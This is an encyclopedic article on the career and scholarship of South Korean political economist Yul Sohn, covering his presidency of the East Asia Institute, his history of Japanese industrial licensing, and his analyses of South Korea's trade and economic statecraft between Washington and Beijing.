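# Yul Sohn: the career and work of a South Korean political economist

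## Education, university posts and the East Asia Institute

Yul Sohn (손열) is a South Korean political scientist who studies Japan, East Asian trade and South Korea's foreign economic policy. He is Professor of International and Japanese Political Economy at the Graduate School of International Studies of Yonsei University in Seoul. From 2018 to 2025 he was president of the East Asia Institute, a private think tank also in Seoul. He first studied the history of Japanese industrial policy, then regional trade and politics, and more recently how South Korea should handle supply chains and technology between the United States and China.

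Political economy and industrial policy are recurring terms in this work. Political economy is the study of how politics and markets shape each other, including why a government protects one industry from foreign competition but not another, and what the protected firms do to keep that protection. Industrial policy is government action to build up chosen industries through subsidies, cheap loans, tariffs or rules about who may enter a business.

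The other two terms concern relations between states. Geoeconomics is the use of trade, investment and technology to gain power over other states, and also the academic study of that practice. Economic statecraft is a government's use of economic tools for foreign policy and security, including defence against other states' use of such tools. The two overlap. A ban on selling chipmaking machines to a rival is an example of both. A stockpile of minerals, kept so that a foreign supplier cannot threaten to cut off deliveries, counts as economic statecraft even though it gives the government no power over other states. Industrial policy can also serve security, since a government may subsidise a battery factory either to create jobs or because it does not trust the country that now supplies the batteries. A scholar trained in industrial policy can therefore move to economic statecraft more easily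 than the different terms suggest.

### From Chicago to Yonsei

Sohn received his doctorate in political science from the University of Chicago in 1994, according to Yonsei GSIS's *Faculty* list. His first long academic post was at Chung-Ang University in Seoul. He was an associate professor of international studies there when Routledge published *Japanese Industrial Governance* (2005), his book on how Japan licensed its industries. At the time, the publisher listed his interests as the political economies of Japan and East Asia.

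Before joining Yonsei, he was also a visiting scholar in Japan, at Waseda and the University of Tokyo, and in the United States, at the University of North Carolina's Chapel Hill campus, according to his speaker biography for the Asan Plenum, a policy conference in Seoul. He also went to the United States on a Fulbright grant to research its relations with the Asia-Pacific region, hosted by T. J. Pempel, an American political scientist who specialises in Japan.

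Sohn became dean of Yonsei's Graduate School of International Studies (GSIS). He held the post at some point between 2013 and 2018, judging by his Asan Plenum biography, which lists him as dean, mentions an article he wrote on the events of 2013, and does not yet list him as president of the East Asia Institute. He has also directed Yonsei's Institute for Global Sustainability. His professorial title has stayed the same throughout. Yonsei GSIS listed him as Professor of International and Japanese Political Economy in November 2024, and Yonsei University still did in March 2026, when Lee Jung-Hoon was dean.

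His interests had spread further than that title suggests. The older Yonsei list gives his fields as Japanese politics and foreign policy, international political economy and the international relations of East Asia. Japan comes first, but foreign policy has replaced industry. The articles in the Asan Plenum biography fit this pattern, covering soft power (a state's capacity to attract others instead of coercing or paying them), the trade agreement between South Korea and the United States, and Japanese plans for an East Asian community.

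In 2012 Sohn was president of the Korean Association for Contemporary Japanese Studies. He also wrote articles reviewing events in South Korea in 2012 and 2013 for *Asian Survey*, an American journal that publishes annual reviews of each Asian country.

Around the same time, he was advising the government. According to the Asan Plenum, he sat on committees of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs; the Korea National Diplomatic Academy, which trains the country's diplomats; and the Northeast Asian History Foundation, a public body that studies the historical disputes between South Korea and its neighbours. The foundation's work suits a scholar of Japan because South Korea and Japan still quarrel over Japan's colonial rule of Korea from 1910 to 1945. His committee seats show that officials wanted to hear from him, but they are not evidence that any particular policy followed his advice.

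### The East Asia Institute

The East Asia Institute is a think tank that aims to bring research into public debate and to influence the region's future. *East Asia Institute* (2014), its self-description for a University of Pennsylvania collection on think tanks, dates its foundation to May 2002. The institute wants the countries of East Asia to form a peaceful community of open, liberal democracies with market economies, and intends to pursue this through research, education and international exchange. This is a broad political aim, and it matters when reading the institute's work, because analysts who start from it will tend to treat China's political system as a difficulty for regional order and Japan's as common ground.

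The institute is a private non-profit organisation. Hong-koo Lee, a former prime minister, chaired it for its first ten years, and Young-sun Ha, an emeritus professor of Seoul National University, has chaired it since 2012. Sohn was its third president, after Byung-kook Kim (2002 to 2008) and Sook Jong Lee (2008 to 2018). Before becoming president, he chaired the institute's Japan Research Center and a programme called Global Net while he was dean at Yonsei.

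The institute divides its research among seven centres. Four cover national security, China, Japan and North Korea. The others cover democracy, innovation and the future, and "Trade, Technology, and Transformation", which is the closest to Sohn's recent writing. The institute also runs the *Journal of East Asian Studies*, an English-language social science journal that began in 2001 and appears three times a year. Cambridge University Press has published it since 2016. The editorship is separate from the institute's presidency. Thomas Pepinsky, a political scientist at Cornell University, became editor-in-chief in 2023, and the journal published a special issue on South Korea's international relations in 2024.

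The institute spends a good part of the year teaching. Students can attend a seminar on Korean politics in the first half of the year and one on Korean diplomacy in the second, which covers topics including competition between the United States and China. Ha runs a smaller weekly reading group. The institute also takes interns under agreements with Stanford University and Sohn's graduate school at Yonsei.

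The institute's influence on South Korean foreign policy is hard to measure. The University of Pennsylvania ranked it 89th among the world's think tanks in 2017, but that ranking relied largely on the opinions of people in the field and so measured reputation. The institute also belongs to the Council of Councils, a network of foreign-policy institutes that the Council on Foreign Relations in New York brings together.

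The careers of its presidents are better evidence. Sook Jong Lee advised the foreign and unification ministries while she led the institute, according to Policy Forum's *Sook Jong Lee*. She was also a professor of public administration at Sungkyunkwan University at the time. Chaesung Chun, who succeeded Sohn, teaches at Seoul National University and advises those two ministries, the defence ministry, the army and the navy, according to his biography, *Chaesung CHUN*. Sohn's record is similar. The institute is independent in that it is private, but the government regularly consults the professors who run it. That gives its papers a good chance of reaching officials, but it may also make its authors slower to recommend anything officials would find outlandish.

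The clearest case of public funding at the institute is its web journal on North Korea, Global NK: Zoom & Connect. Chun acknowledges in his greeting to readers that the Ministry of Unification sponsors the journal. The ministry handles South Korea's relations with the North, so it has a direct interest in the journal's subject. This one sponsorship does not show who funds the institute as a whole, or its work on trade and Japan.

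### The presidency, 2018 to 2025

The journal grew out of a project from Sohn's first year in office. In November 2018 the institute opened an English-language website, Global North Korea, to collect articles and videos about the country from governments, research institutes and the press. The East Asia Institute (2021) presented the site as a way to follow outside powers' strategies towards North Korea and their results. The institute favoured a mixture of sanctions, deterrence, engagement and support for change inside the country. In the second half of 2023 it added a monthly video series, in Korean and English, on North Korea's foreign relations since the failed US-North Korean summit in Hanoi in 2019. Won Gon Park, who heads the institute's North Korea centre, led the series.

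Sohn's own role is easier to see in the institute's work on Japan. Since 2013 the institute had run a yearly opinion poll in South Korea and Japan with Genron NPO, a non-profit think tank in Tokyo. The poll began before Sohn became president, but it gained new interest during his term because relations between the two countries worsened for a time. According to the title of 言論NPO's press release on the 2022 results, *2020年大幅に悪化した日韓両国の国民意識は改善傾向に* (2022), public feeling in both countries was improving after a sharp decline in 2020.

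The share of South Koreans with an unfavourable impression of Japan rose from 49.9% in 2019 to 71.6% in 2020, then fell to 63.2% in 2021 and 52.8% in 2022. Among Japanese respondents, unfavourable impressions of South Korea fell from 48.8% to 40.3% between 2021 and 2022. Both countries recorded their largest improvement since the poll began. The share of Japanese who thought relations were bad also fell, from 52.7% to 39.8%, the lowest figure in the series.

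Genron NPO described South Korean opinion as back at its 2019 level, which slightly overstates the recovery, since the 2022 figure was still almost three points higher. Opinion had swung by more than twenty points in a single year, and most of that swing was undone within two, which suggests that many South Koreans were reacting to current disputes and had no fixed view of Japan. This was fairly good news for a president who wanted the two countries to work together, although opinion could presumably worsen again just as quickly. The same poll found that South Korean attitudes to China were getting worse on a range of questions.

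Sohn took the following year's findings to Tokyo, where on 15 December 2023 he gave the opening presentation at a roundtable on Japanese and South Korean public opinion, with the subtitle "Convergence and Divergence over Contentious Issues". The Japanese think tank Asia Pacific Initiative hosted the event, and its notice, *API hosts a Roundtable with Dr. Sohn Yul* (2023), lists him as both a professor at Yonsei and president of the East Asia Institute. Like Lee before him and Chun after him, he ran the institute while holding a university chair.

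Chun took over as president in 2025, but Sohn remained involved. In 2026 Global NK's *Board Members* lists him on the site's five-member steering committee, along with Chun and Ha, with "Professor, Yonsei University" as his only title.

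## The 2005 book on how Japan licensed its industries

Sohn was writing about Japanese industrial policy twenty years before he became president of the East Asia Institute. His chapter on the rise of the Japanese licensing system appeared in *Is Japan really changing its ways?*, a collection on regulatory reform (Carlile and Tilton, 1998). His book *Japanese Industrial Governance: Protectionism and the Licensing State* followed in 2005. The project may go back to his dissertation, since the chapter came out four years after his doctorate, but this is unconfirmed.

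In the book, Sohn argues that Japan's heavy use of licensing grew out of a long effort to protect Japanese industry from foreign companies, above all the British and American multinationals that expanded in Japan between the world wars.

### How licensing works

Licensing (*kyoninka*) forbids an activity to everyone and then permits it to chosen firms. A company cannot start work until a ministry agrees, whereas under ordinary regulation it can start and faces a penalty if it breaks the rules. According to Sohn, Japanese ministries used this power to control firms' entry into an industry, their exit from it, and their specific investment decisions. Firms complained that officials discouraged applications or refused to accept them, and a firm that could not submit an application had no formal refusal to challenge.

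By Sohn's figures, Japan had more than 10,000 kinds of licence. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) and the Ministry of Finance together held more than 30 percent of them. The count probably dates from before 2001, when MITI became the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. It shows how common licensing was, but a permit for a minor trade counts as much as one for an oil refinery.

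Other scholars had described how Japan helped chosen industries with subsidies, cheap credit and tax breaks. Sohn argues that these measures worked together with licences. If a government subsidises an industry that anyone can enter, the money attracts newcomers, who may build too many factories and drive prices down. A licence limits how many firms share the benefit. Officials can also withhold a licence from a firm that ignores their wishes.

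Credit strengthened this hold after the Second World War. In *MITI and the Japanese Miracle*, his history of the ministry, the American political scientist Chalmers Johnson reports that Japanese companies' own capital fell from around 66 percent of their total capital before the war to around 16 percent in 1972. Large firms borrowed the rest from banks that depended on the Bank of Japan, which followed the Ministry of Finance. A company therefore needed the government's goodwill both to enter an industry and to pay for its factories.

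### From the unequal treaties to licensing

Sohn's history begins in the Meiji era (1868–1912), when Japan's leaders set out to build modern industries. They could not raise tariffs, as most governments in that position would have, because treaties imposed by the Western powers kept Japan's import duties low. So they looked for other barriers and began to promote mergers and cartels, in which firms agree to limit output, fix prices or divide a market.

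When a cartel's members raise their prices, an outsider can enter the market and undercut them. This became a serious problem in the 1920s, as foreign multinationals invested directly in key Japanese industries. A tariff on finished goods would not have stopped them, since it does not apply to products assembled inside the country. Licensing dealt with the problem by controlling who could enter the market. Together with subsidies, it helped create markets that operated much like cartels and left foreign companies little room to grow.

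Military officers who expected a total war, which would draw on the whole economy, wanted Japan to become self-sufficient. Sohn attributes the licensing system to both this goal and the need to stabilise markets that foreign firms were entering.

### Petroleum

Sohn gives a chapter each to petroleum and automobiles. Foreign companies entered Japan's oil market long before the 1920s. The business historian Takeo Kikkawa, in *International Competitiveness of Japan's Petroleum Industry*, dates the Japanese branch of Socony, an American company in the Standard Oil group, to 1893. Rising Sun, which soon joined the British-Dutch group Royal Dutch Shell, followed in 1900. In 1910 these two companies formed a kerosene cartel with the Japanese firms Hoden and Nippon Oil. Meiji leaders had promoted cartels to protect domestic industry, but this one gave the foreign companies 65 percent of sales and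 the Japanese firms 35 percent.

By the mid-1920s Nippon Oil and another Japanese firm, Ogura, were importing crude oil and refining it in Japan to compete with foreign companies that shipped in finished products. The government supported them, but they had limited success. Kikkawa (1993), in *International Cartel and Domestic Cartel in Japan*, examines the six-company gasoline agreement of 1932, under which Rising Sun and Socony's successor together still held 53 percent of sales. The two agreements cover different fuels, so the fall from 65 percent is only a rough measure of the Japanese firms' progress.

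The Petroleum Industry Law of 27 March 1934 required companies to hold a government licence to import or refine oil. The newspaper report *Petroleum Laws*, from November of that year, describes the law's aims as building up large oil reserves at the foreign companies' expense and encouraging refining in Japan. The Northern Advocate's *Quotas and Prices* (1934) lists the terms that worried foreign firms most: each company had to store six months' supply, the government could set quotas and prices, and all growth in the trade would go to Japanese suppliers. A foreign company could keep its existing sales, but it had to pay for new storage and could not recover the cost by expanding. Its market share would shrink every year that the market grew.

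The British, American and Dutch governments protested. Standard-Vacuum, which took over Socony's Japanese business, was the largest single American direct investment in Asia before the war, according to *The Standard-Vacuum Oil Company and United States East Asian Policy, 1933-1941* (1975).

Kikkawa finds that the companies themselves put up no significant resistance to the law's enactment, because they expected it to restrain aggressive Japanese competitors such as Matsukata, which dealt in Soviet oil. They may have welcomed a control on newcomers and objected only when they learned how the government would share out the quotas. This complicates Sohn's argument, because licensing favoured firms already in the market, and in 1934 some of the largest of these were foreign. The oil law fits his broad account of licensing as a way to regulate competition better than the narrower idea of licensing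 as a barrier to foreign firms.

### Automobiles

The car industry offers stronger support for Sohn's view that the licensing system has roots earlier than the 1930s. A 1918 law subsidised trucks that the army could requisition in wartime, but only if they came from authorised makers with majority Japanese ownership. Official authorisation and a nationality test were therefore in place before Ford and General Motors (GM) opened their Japanese assembly plants. The law also suggests that military needs could produce something close to licensing.

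The two American companies soon had a near monopoly. Toyota's *The Japanese Automotive Market*, part of the company's official history, puts the number of vehicles assembled from imported parts at 28,087 in 1929. The figure fell to 13,327 in 1932, during the Depression, and recovered to 30,884 in 1934. The government first responded by combining three weak Japanese makers and having them build a standard vehicle. They completed nine prototypes in March 1932, but the scheme collapsed two years later.

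According to Toyota's *Toyoda Automatic Loom Works Designates a Licensed Company*, Nissan's founder, Yoshisuke Ayukawa, then proposed an alliance with GM that would begin with parts and bring Chevrolet production under Japanese control over twenty years. The Ministry of War opposed the plan, and it failed. The dispute matches Sohn's distinction between two groups of Japanese mercantilists, who believed that a state should build up its own industries against those of its rivals. One group wanted to do this through trade, while the other wanted self-sufficiency.

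The cabinet approved a draft automobile law on 9 August 1935. Neville (1935), in *The Chargé in Japan (Neville) to the Secretary of State*, a telegram from the American embassy in Tokyo, listed its main terms:

- Companies would need a licence to assemble automobiles or make parts.
- Only companies organised under Japanese law, with Japanese subjects holding most of the stock, could receive one.
- Existing companies could continue at their present capacity, but any expansion would fall under the new controls.

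The U.S. State Department classed the proposal as a violation of the two countries' 1911 commercial treaty. But its published papers for 1935 contain only four documents on the matter, compared with 79 on oil monopolies in Japan and Manchuria.

The law took effect on 11 July 1936. Grew (1936), in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, reported the day before that it applied to makers of more than 3,000 cars a year and to engines above 750 cubic centimetres. Small workshops could operate without a licence, but any firm that hoped to compete with Ford needed one. Toyoda Automatic Loom Works, the parent of Toyota, applied on 23 July and received its licence on 19 September, the same day as Nissan. A third company had to wait until 1941. Licensed firms received five years of tax exemptions and had to obey the government's production orders, the combination of licence, reward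 and control that Sohn describes.

The law capped Ford's and GM's output, and the government also raised the duty on imported engines from 35 to 60 percent. Ford negotiated with Toyota and Nissan in 1938 and 1939 but reached no agreement. Both American companies stopped production in Japan in 1939.

The two cases show that licensing could hold back foreign firms, and in the car industry help to remove them. They are less useful for explaining why Japan adopted it. Oil and trucks both mattered to the army, especially after it occupied Manchuria in 1931, and foreign companies led both markets, so it is hard to tell whether either pressure would have been enough alone. Foreign oil companies had also been in Japan for about forty years before the 1934 law, so their presence cannot explain its timing. An industry with strong foreign competitors and no military value would have been a better test.

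### The debate with Johnson, Gao and Gerschenkron

Much of the earlier writing on Japan drew on the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, who argued that late-industrialising countries can improve their position by creating political institutions suited to their circumstances. Lateness puts these countries under pressure but can also be an advantage. Japan, for instance, could adopt the best foreign technology and use state-backed finance to build large firms quickly.

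Scholars disagreed about how Japan managed this. E. H. Norman, writing before Gerschenkron, credited a small group of exceptionally able leaders. William Lockwood gave more weight to Japanese culture and described the ties between government and business as "a web with no spider", meaning nobody controlled the whole.

Johnson thought the government played a larger part in directing the economy. He is the best-known theorist of the developmental state, one that makes economic growth its main aim and steers private firms towards it. The Japanese economy grew 55-fold between 1946 and 1976, and Johnson thought the government's industrial policy deserved more of the credit. He doubted that a special Japanese talent for cooperation could explain the growth, because South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore were beginning to match it.

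Johnson pointed out that Hugh Patrick, one of the economists who credited free markets, admitted that increases in labour and capital and their better use left over 40 percent of output growth unexplained. Industrial policy could account for some of that remaining growth, but so could other causes. Johnson recognised this and set out to show that policy had changed investment in particular industries.

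Sohn agrees that the state mattered. He objects that the standard accounts explain its policies mainly through struggles among Japanese officials, politicians and firms, and treat the outside world as background. He calls this an "inside-out" approach and proposes to work from the outside in. The label is a little unfair to Johnson, who traced Japanese cooperation partly to late development, the need to trade and balance-of-payments limits. Sohn adds a specific outside pressure (foreign companies investing in Japan) and an account of the institution that Japan built in response.

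Sohn also disagrees with Johnson about dates. Johnson's study begins in 1925, and Sohn reads it as treating the 1920s as an old order that the 1930s swept away. He says much the same of Bai Gao, who explained the rise of Japanese developmental thinking through security fears and the Great Depression. Sohn sees more gradual change, in which planners for total war added their ideas to a Meiji tradition of promoting cartels and mergers. His attention to ideas was less new, since Gao had already written *Economic Ideology and Japanese Industrial Policy*, which Tilton reviewed in 1998. Sohn takes the history of those ideas back to the Meiji era and stresses the split between supporters of trade and supporters of self-sufficiency.

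Sohn argues that the state and business shared power, and that neither controlled the other. Officials used licences to set the general direction, while licensed firms decided much of the detail. This account fits the drafting of the automobile law quite well, since ministries heard from Toyoda, Nissan, Mitsubishi and others in August and September 1934. It fits the war years less well, because the government then made the car companies concentrate on trucks.

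Sohn writes that foreign economic pressure was not "the overriding factor" in the rise of licensing before the 1930s, and that Meiji ideas do not explain everything that came later. On the book's jacket, the publisher makes the bolder claim that the core of the system resulted from protecting young industries and keeping foreigners out. Sohn's more cautious account is easier to defend but harder to test, because he does not say how much weight foreign pressure should carry relative to war planning and domestic politics.

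### Licensing after the war

Control over entry did not always give the government the results it wanted. A second Petroleum Industry Law, passed in 1962, was meant to secure a stable oil supply. Officials tried to preserve each refiner's market share, and Kikkawa argues that this kept too many small companies alive. At the end of fiscal 1998, Japan still had 29 oil refiners and wholesalers, whose combined business was about the size of one major international oil company's. The government intervened because firms were weak, but its intervention kept them that way. This is a drawback of the power-sharing that Sohn describes, since firms with a secure place in a market have little reason to merge or improve.

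Shimamoto (2021), in *Unintended consequences of industrial policy*, found similar problems in other industries where the government tried to limit the number of firms. The government set up a single civilian aircraft company in 1959, with six manufacturers as subcontractors. They were paid their costs plus a profit, so they had little reason to save money, and the company lost 14.5 billion yen in fiscal 1970 alone. In petrochemicals, officials favoured a few large producers, but newcomers found ways around the policy and the industry ended up with far too much capacity. The results were better in computers, where firms resisted a plan for a national company and MITI then let them cooperate on development and sales while competing in production.

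These cases support Sohn's claim that firms had real power, but they cast doubt on how much leverage entry controls gave the state, because a ministry could choose which firms to favour and still fail to control what they did next.

Noble (2025), in *Japan's New Industrial Policy*, reaches a similarly mixed judgement. Companies accepted MITI's broad authority but nearly always blocked interference they thought excessive, and industrial policy contributed to Japan's rapid growth, or at least did not prevent it. Japan liberalised its economy from the 1980s and its firms moved more production abroad, but industrial policy has since returned to prominence, largely because the government sees China as a security threat. In its concern with security, current policy is closer to Sohn's cases from the 1930s, when officials worried about who owned the factories the army might need, than to the postwar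 boom that Johnson set out to explain.

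## From Japan to East Asian trade and regional politics

In the late 2000s Sohn turned from Japanese industry to Japan's rivalry with China. In his 2005 book he had examined how foreign companies influenced Japan's rules. He now studied how governments use trade agreements and regional organisations to gain influence over each other, and South Korea's choices gradually became his main subject.

### Japan's plan for an East Asian community

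In *Japan's new regionalism*, published in *Asian Survey*, Sohn (2010) asks why Japan began to promote an "East Asian Community" in the early 2000s. Japanese leaders wanted democracy, human rights and the rule of law to hold this community together, and they concentrated on Southeast Asia, Australia and India. Most scholars explained regional cooperation by trade, but Japan's trade was growing with China instead. In the Waseda University discussion-paper version, Sohn reports that China's share of Japan's trade rose from 11 percent in 1998 to 21 percent in 2006, while trade with Southeast Asia, Australia, New Zealand and India stayed roughly level.

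Sohn argues that Japan was practising soft balancing, countering a stronger state through diplomacy and institutions instead of armed force. Japan could not confront China, a vital economic partner, or cut trade with it without harming Japan's own recovery. China was also winning friends in ways that Japan's military alliance with the United States could not counter. During the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, China kept its currency stable and offered cheap loans to Southeast Asian countries, while Japan dropped its plan for an Asian monetary fund under American pressure. China then offered the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) a free trade agreement, with some tariff cuts in advance.

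Sohn follows Japan's response through speeches, foreign ministry papers and newspaper reports. In Singapore in January 2002, Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi proposed a regional community. At the time, his government thought the region was too diverse to unite around shared values and planned to begin with practical cooperation. In June 2004 the foreign ministry argued for including Australia, New Zealand and India, but still noted that Asian countries disagreed about democracy and human rights. In 2005 the government finally settled on "universal values" as the common bond, which made those three democracies natural members.

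This order of events is Sohn's best evidence, because Japan chose the members it wanted before it settled on the principle that qualified them. But Japan may have had concerns besides China. The United States objected to an Asia-only summit in early 2005, and Japan endorsed the same values in a joint statement with Washington that February. An economic motive is also possible despite the trade figures, because Japanese manufacturers had built production networks across Southeast Asia and could lose business if Chinese competitors paid lower tariffs there.

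Australia, New Zealand and India joined the first East Asia Summit, in Kuala Lumpur in December 2005. Shin (2007), in *Cross Currents*, notes that Indonesia and Singapore had supported Japan's effort to include them. China then persuaded Malaysia to leave community-building mainly to ASEAN Plus Three, an older group made up of the ASEAN members, China, Japan and South Korea. Sohn calls the summit a short-lived victory for Japan, which had blocked China's design for it but achieved little else.

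Sohn had been harsher the year before in *Japan between Alliance and Community* (2009), a briefing for the East Asia Institute. He concluded that soft balancing had failed if its purpose was to attract Japan's neighbours. He later blamed this partly on Japan's conduct, arguing that a government that discouraged open discussion of the "comfort women", whom the Japanese military had forced into sexual slavery, was a poor advocate of human rights. Shin's account of the summit supports him on Japan's conduct. China and South Korea refused to hold their usual three-way meeting with Japan because Koizumi kept visiting the Yasukuni shrine, which honours Japan's war dead, including convicted war criminals.

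The 2009 briefing also advised Japan to stop trying to fit the United States into every Asian organisation. Japan could join Asian groups and keep a separate link to Washington. Sohn expected the United States to accept being left out of an Asian trade agreement as long as it had bilateral agreements with important members such as Japan or South Korea.

### Securitizing the Korea–US trade agreement

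South Korea and the United States signed such an agreement in 2007. Sohn and Min Gyo Koo, a professor of public administration at Seoul National University, studied it in "Securitizing Trade," published in *International Relations of the Asia-Pacific* in 2011.

To securitize an issue is to present it as a matter of national security, so that people accept measures they might otherwise resist. The international relations scholar Barry Buzan and his colleagues developed the idea. A trade agreement usually divides industries, with exporters supporting it and farmers who fear cheap imports opposing it. If a president presents the same agreement as a way to keep a military ally, the farmers' losses can seem justified for the sake of the country's safety. This also gives the president's office a reason to take over decisions that a trade ministry would normally make. Opponents then have to address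 the alliance as well as economic effects such as the price of beef.

Sohn and Koo argue that strategic calculations by top policymakers in both countries made the surprise launch of the talks possible. These calculations helped resolve old disputes over South Korea's ban on American beef and its screen quotas, which reserved cinema time for Korean films. Sohn and Koo call this "re-securitizing" trade, because the United States had also tied trade to its alliances during the Cold War.

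In a 2019 article in *The Pacific Review*, Sohn cites supporting evidence from his interview with Bae Gi-chan, a former presidential secretary for Northeast Asian affairs. According to Bae, South Korea was taking a more independent course in military matters, and closer economic ties were meant to make up for any estrangement this caused. Bae gave this account in July 2009, two years after the signing, so it may make the original decision sound more strategic than it was.

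Koo himself had already offered a different explanation in a 2010 article, *Embracing Free Trade Agreements, Korean Style*, which linked South Korea's trade agreements to a change in its economic policy. The government had long promoted exports while protecting weaker industries, and it was moving towards more open markets without giving up its role in guiding the economy. The two explanations are compatible, because economic policy could have made trade agreements attractive in general while security concerns influenced the choice of the United States as a partner and the timing of the talks.

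Security arguments were less effective once the agreement reached the legislatures. Sohn and Koo blame the delay in ratification on a lack of bipartisan support, particularly in the United States. They conclude that the United States was losing its power to provide allies with both security and open trade. But Congress approved the agreement in 2011, the year their article appeared, and Seo finds that lawmakers' electoral interests mattered in that vote as well as security ties. Zakharova (2012), in *Free Trade Agreements and Their Controversial Nature*, contrasts the single year of official negotiations with the years the two parliaments took to ratify the agreement. The delay shows the limits of securitization in domestic politics, but it is weak evidence of American decline, since domestic disputes over trade can hold up an agreement even in a powerful country.

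### South Korea as a broker

In *Attracting Neighbors* (2011), an article in the *Korean Journal of Policy Studies*, Sohn returned to China and Japan, comparing the regional plans they offered their neighbours and asking what the plans' successes and failures meant for Korea. China had taken the initiative, Japan had responded, and China was striking back at the time he wrote. Sohn concludes that such rivalry is not necessarily zero-sum, because each country has to win others over. Smaller countries could benefit if they were free to accept offers from both sides.

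His essay *동아시아의 꿈* ("The Dream of East Asia") gives South Korea a more active part. It compares the regional order of 2014 with that of 1894, when China and Japan went to war over Korea. Sohn argues that South Korea, as a middle power, should help the United States, China and Japan build trust and reconcile their interests, and should design institutions that give their competing organisations different jobs. The role is attractive, but it depends on the larger powers wanting a broker.

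By 2019 Sohn was less hopeful. He wrote in his *Pacific Review* article that the link between economics and security had turned "from positive to negative". In 2007 a single agreement with the United States had promised both trade and a stronger alliance, but now South Korea was under pressure to give up economic benefits for security, or the reverse.

### Three choices between Washington and Beijing

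*South Korea's Economic Statecraft* (2023), which Sohn wrote with Hyo-young Lee of the Korea National Diplomatic Academy, uses three episodes from the 2010s to explain this dilemma. It stresses South Korea's asymmetric interdependence with China, meaning that South Korea would lose much more than China if they stopped trading. In 2020 China accounted for 24.6 percent of South Korea's trade, while South Korea accounted for only 6.0 percent of China's.

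In late 2010 the United States asked South Korea to join negotiations for the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a Pacific trade agreement that did not include China. Washington saw the TPP partly as a way to limit Chinese economic influence. According to Sohn and Lee, China entered talks on a bilateral trade agreement with South Korea to keep South Korea out of the TPP. Kim (2022), in *中国と東アジアの地域秩序*, a study of China and the regional order, similarly describes China as promoting trade agreements in a way that would limit the TPP's influence.

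An agreement with China offered South Korea better access to its largest export market. Joining the TPP would have pleased the United States and given South Korea a say in the region's trade rules. South Korea put the talks with China first, and the United States pressed it to reconsider.

The episode shows that both powers wanted South Korea on their side, but it does not show that Chinese pressure decided the matter. Sohn and Lee report that Seoul hoped to become a global trading hub through bilateral agreements with the United States, the European Union and China. South Korea had already signed one with the United States, so the TPP offered it less than it offered Japan, which had no such agreement. Staying out therefore made commercial sense even without a threat from Beijing. The Trump administration later withdrew the United States from the TPP, so South Korea lost less by having stayed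 out.

China proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2013. South Korean companies stood to gain from the projects it would finance, but the United States opposed the bank because it might weaken the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank. Joining therefore risked a quarrel with South Korea's main ally. Seoul took no public position until the deadline for founding members approached, then joined in 2015 with 56 other countries.

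This long hesitation supports Sohn and Lee's point that the alliance limits South Korea's economic choices. It is weaker evidence of vulnerability to China, since they report no Chinese threat in this case. South Korea also gave up very little in the end, as it became a founding member and kept its alliance. Waiting may simply have been good tactics, because Britain, Germany and other American allies announced they would join shortly before South Korea did, which made it harder for Washington to single out Seoul.

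The third dispute was much more costly. South Korea agreed to let the United States install Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD), a system for shooting down ballistic missiles, to protect against North Korea. China objected that the system's powerful radar would weaken China's nuclear and conventional deterrence. Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, said the deployment went "beyond defense needs of the Korean Peninsula".

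South Korea stood to gain protection and a closer alliance. It risked losing Chinese business and also Chinese help with North Korea, since Seoul believed that only Beijing could change the North's behaviour. China cancelled pop-culture exchanges, stopped tourism to South Korea and put non-tariff barriers in the way of South Korean goods and services. President Moon Jae-in's government kept THAAD but offered the "three no's":

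- no additional THAAD deployment;
- no participation in an American-led regional missile-defence system;
- no three-way military alliance with the United States and Japan.

It reportedly also promised to restrict how the existing system operated.

Of the three episodes, this one best supports Sohn and Lee, because China openly used economic pressure to try to change a security decision, but the pressure did not achieve its main aim. How much China gained from the "three no's" depends on whether South Korea would otherwise have done any of those things, which Sohn and Lee do not settle. Seoul has since said the policy was not a commitment to China.

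China also appears to have held back, judging by the trade figures. According to Sohn and Lee, its share of South Korean exports peaked at 26.8 percent in 2019, after the worst of the dispute. Tourism and entertainment were easy targets because China could do without Korean concerts and package tours, but its factories still needed South Korean components, and cutting those off would have hurt China too.

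## South Korea between the United States and China: supply chains and technology

*South Korea's Economic Statecraft* also covers the chips South Korea sells to China and the minerals it buys there. Sohn and Lee wrote the chapter for the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American research institute. They ask how South Korea can keep trading with China without giving Beijing leverage or losing the protection of the United States.

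### How trade becomes leverage

South Korea's asymmetric interdependence with China is fairly recent. In 1992 each country accounted for about 4 percent of the other's trade. By 2020 their annual trade had grown 38-fold, from $6.4 billion to $241.5 billion, and China's share of South Korean trade was about four times South Korea's share of Chinese trade. These shares are only a rough guide to which country would suffer more from a break in trade, because they do not show how easily either could find other customers or suppliers.

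Weaponized interdependence is the use of a strong position in an economic network to coerce those who depend on it. It can work even when the trade involved is worth little. For example, South Korea bought all its imported magnesium ingots from China. The ingots go into the aluminium alloy used in car bodies, so a government that stopped selling them could hold up production of far more valuable goods. China also supplied 94.7 percent of South Korea's imported tungsten oxide, which chipmakers use, and 83.5 percent of its imported lithium hydroxide, which goes into electric-car batteries.

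Sohn and Lee count 3,941 imported items for which South Korea relied on a single source for more than 80 percent of its supply. China was that source for 1,850 of them. Some of these goods are presumably trivial, and others may be easy to buy elsewhere at a slightly higher price, so the number of real vulnerabilities is probably much smaller.

China's share of South Korean exports fell from its 2019 peak of 26.8 percent to 23.1 percent in 2022, although Sohn and Lee attribute the 2022 drop mainly to China's Covid restrictions and weak economy. Its share of South Korean imports rose from 16.8 percent in 2010 to 22.5 percent in 2021. This combination is worrying because a factory has to stop when it runs out of a necessary material, whereas a company that loses a customer can look for another.

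### Four challenges

Sohn and Lee divide South Korea's problem into four challenges. One is supply-chain disruption, which can occur without hostile intent. When Covid-19 closed car-parts factories in China in early 2020, South Korean carmakers ran short of parts and temporarily stopped production at home.

Depending on a single supplier makes such a stoppage more likely and gives the supplier's government power. Sohn and Lee give the example of 2010, when China banned exports of rare earths (metals used in magnets and electronics) to Japan during a territorial dispute.

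Coercion, the third challenge, is the deliberate use of that power, as in the THAAD dispute. Sohn and Lee recommend diversifying trade, strengthening domestic industries and acting jointly with like-minded countries, including through sanctions. Joint sanctions would be hard to reconcile with their other aim of assuring China that South Korea does not mean to exclude it.

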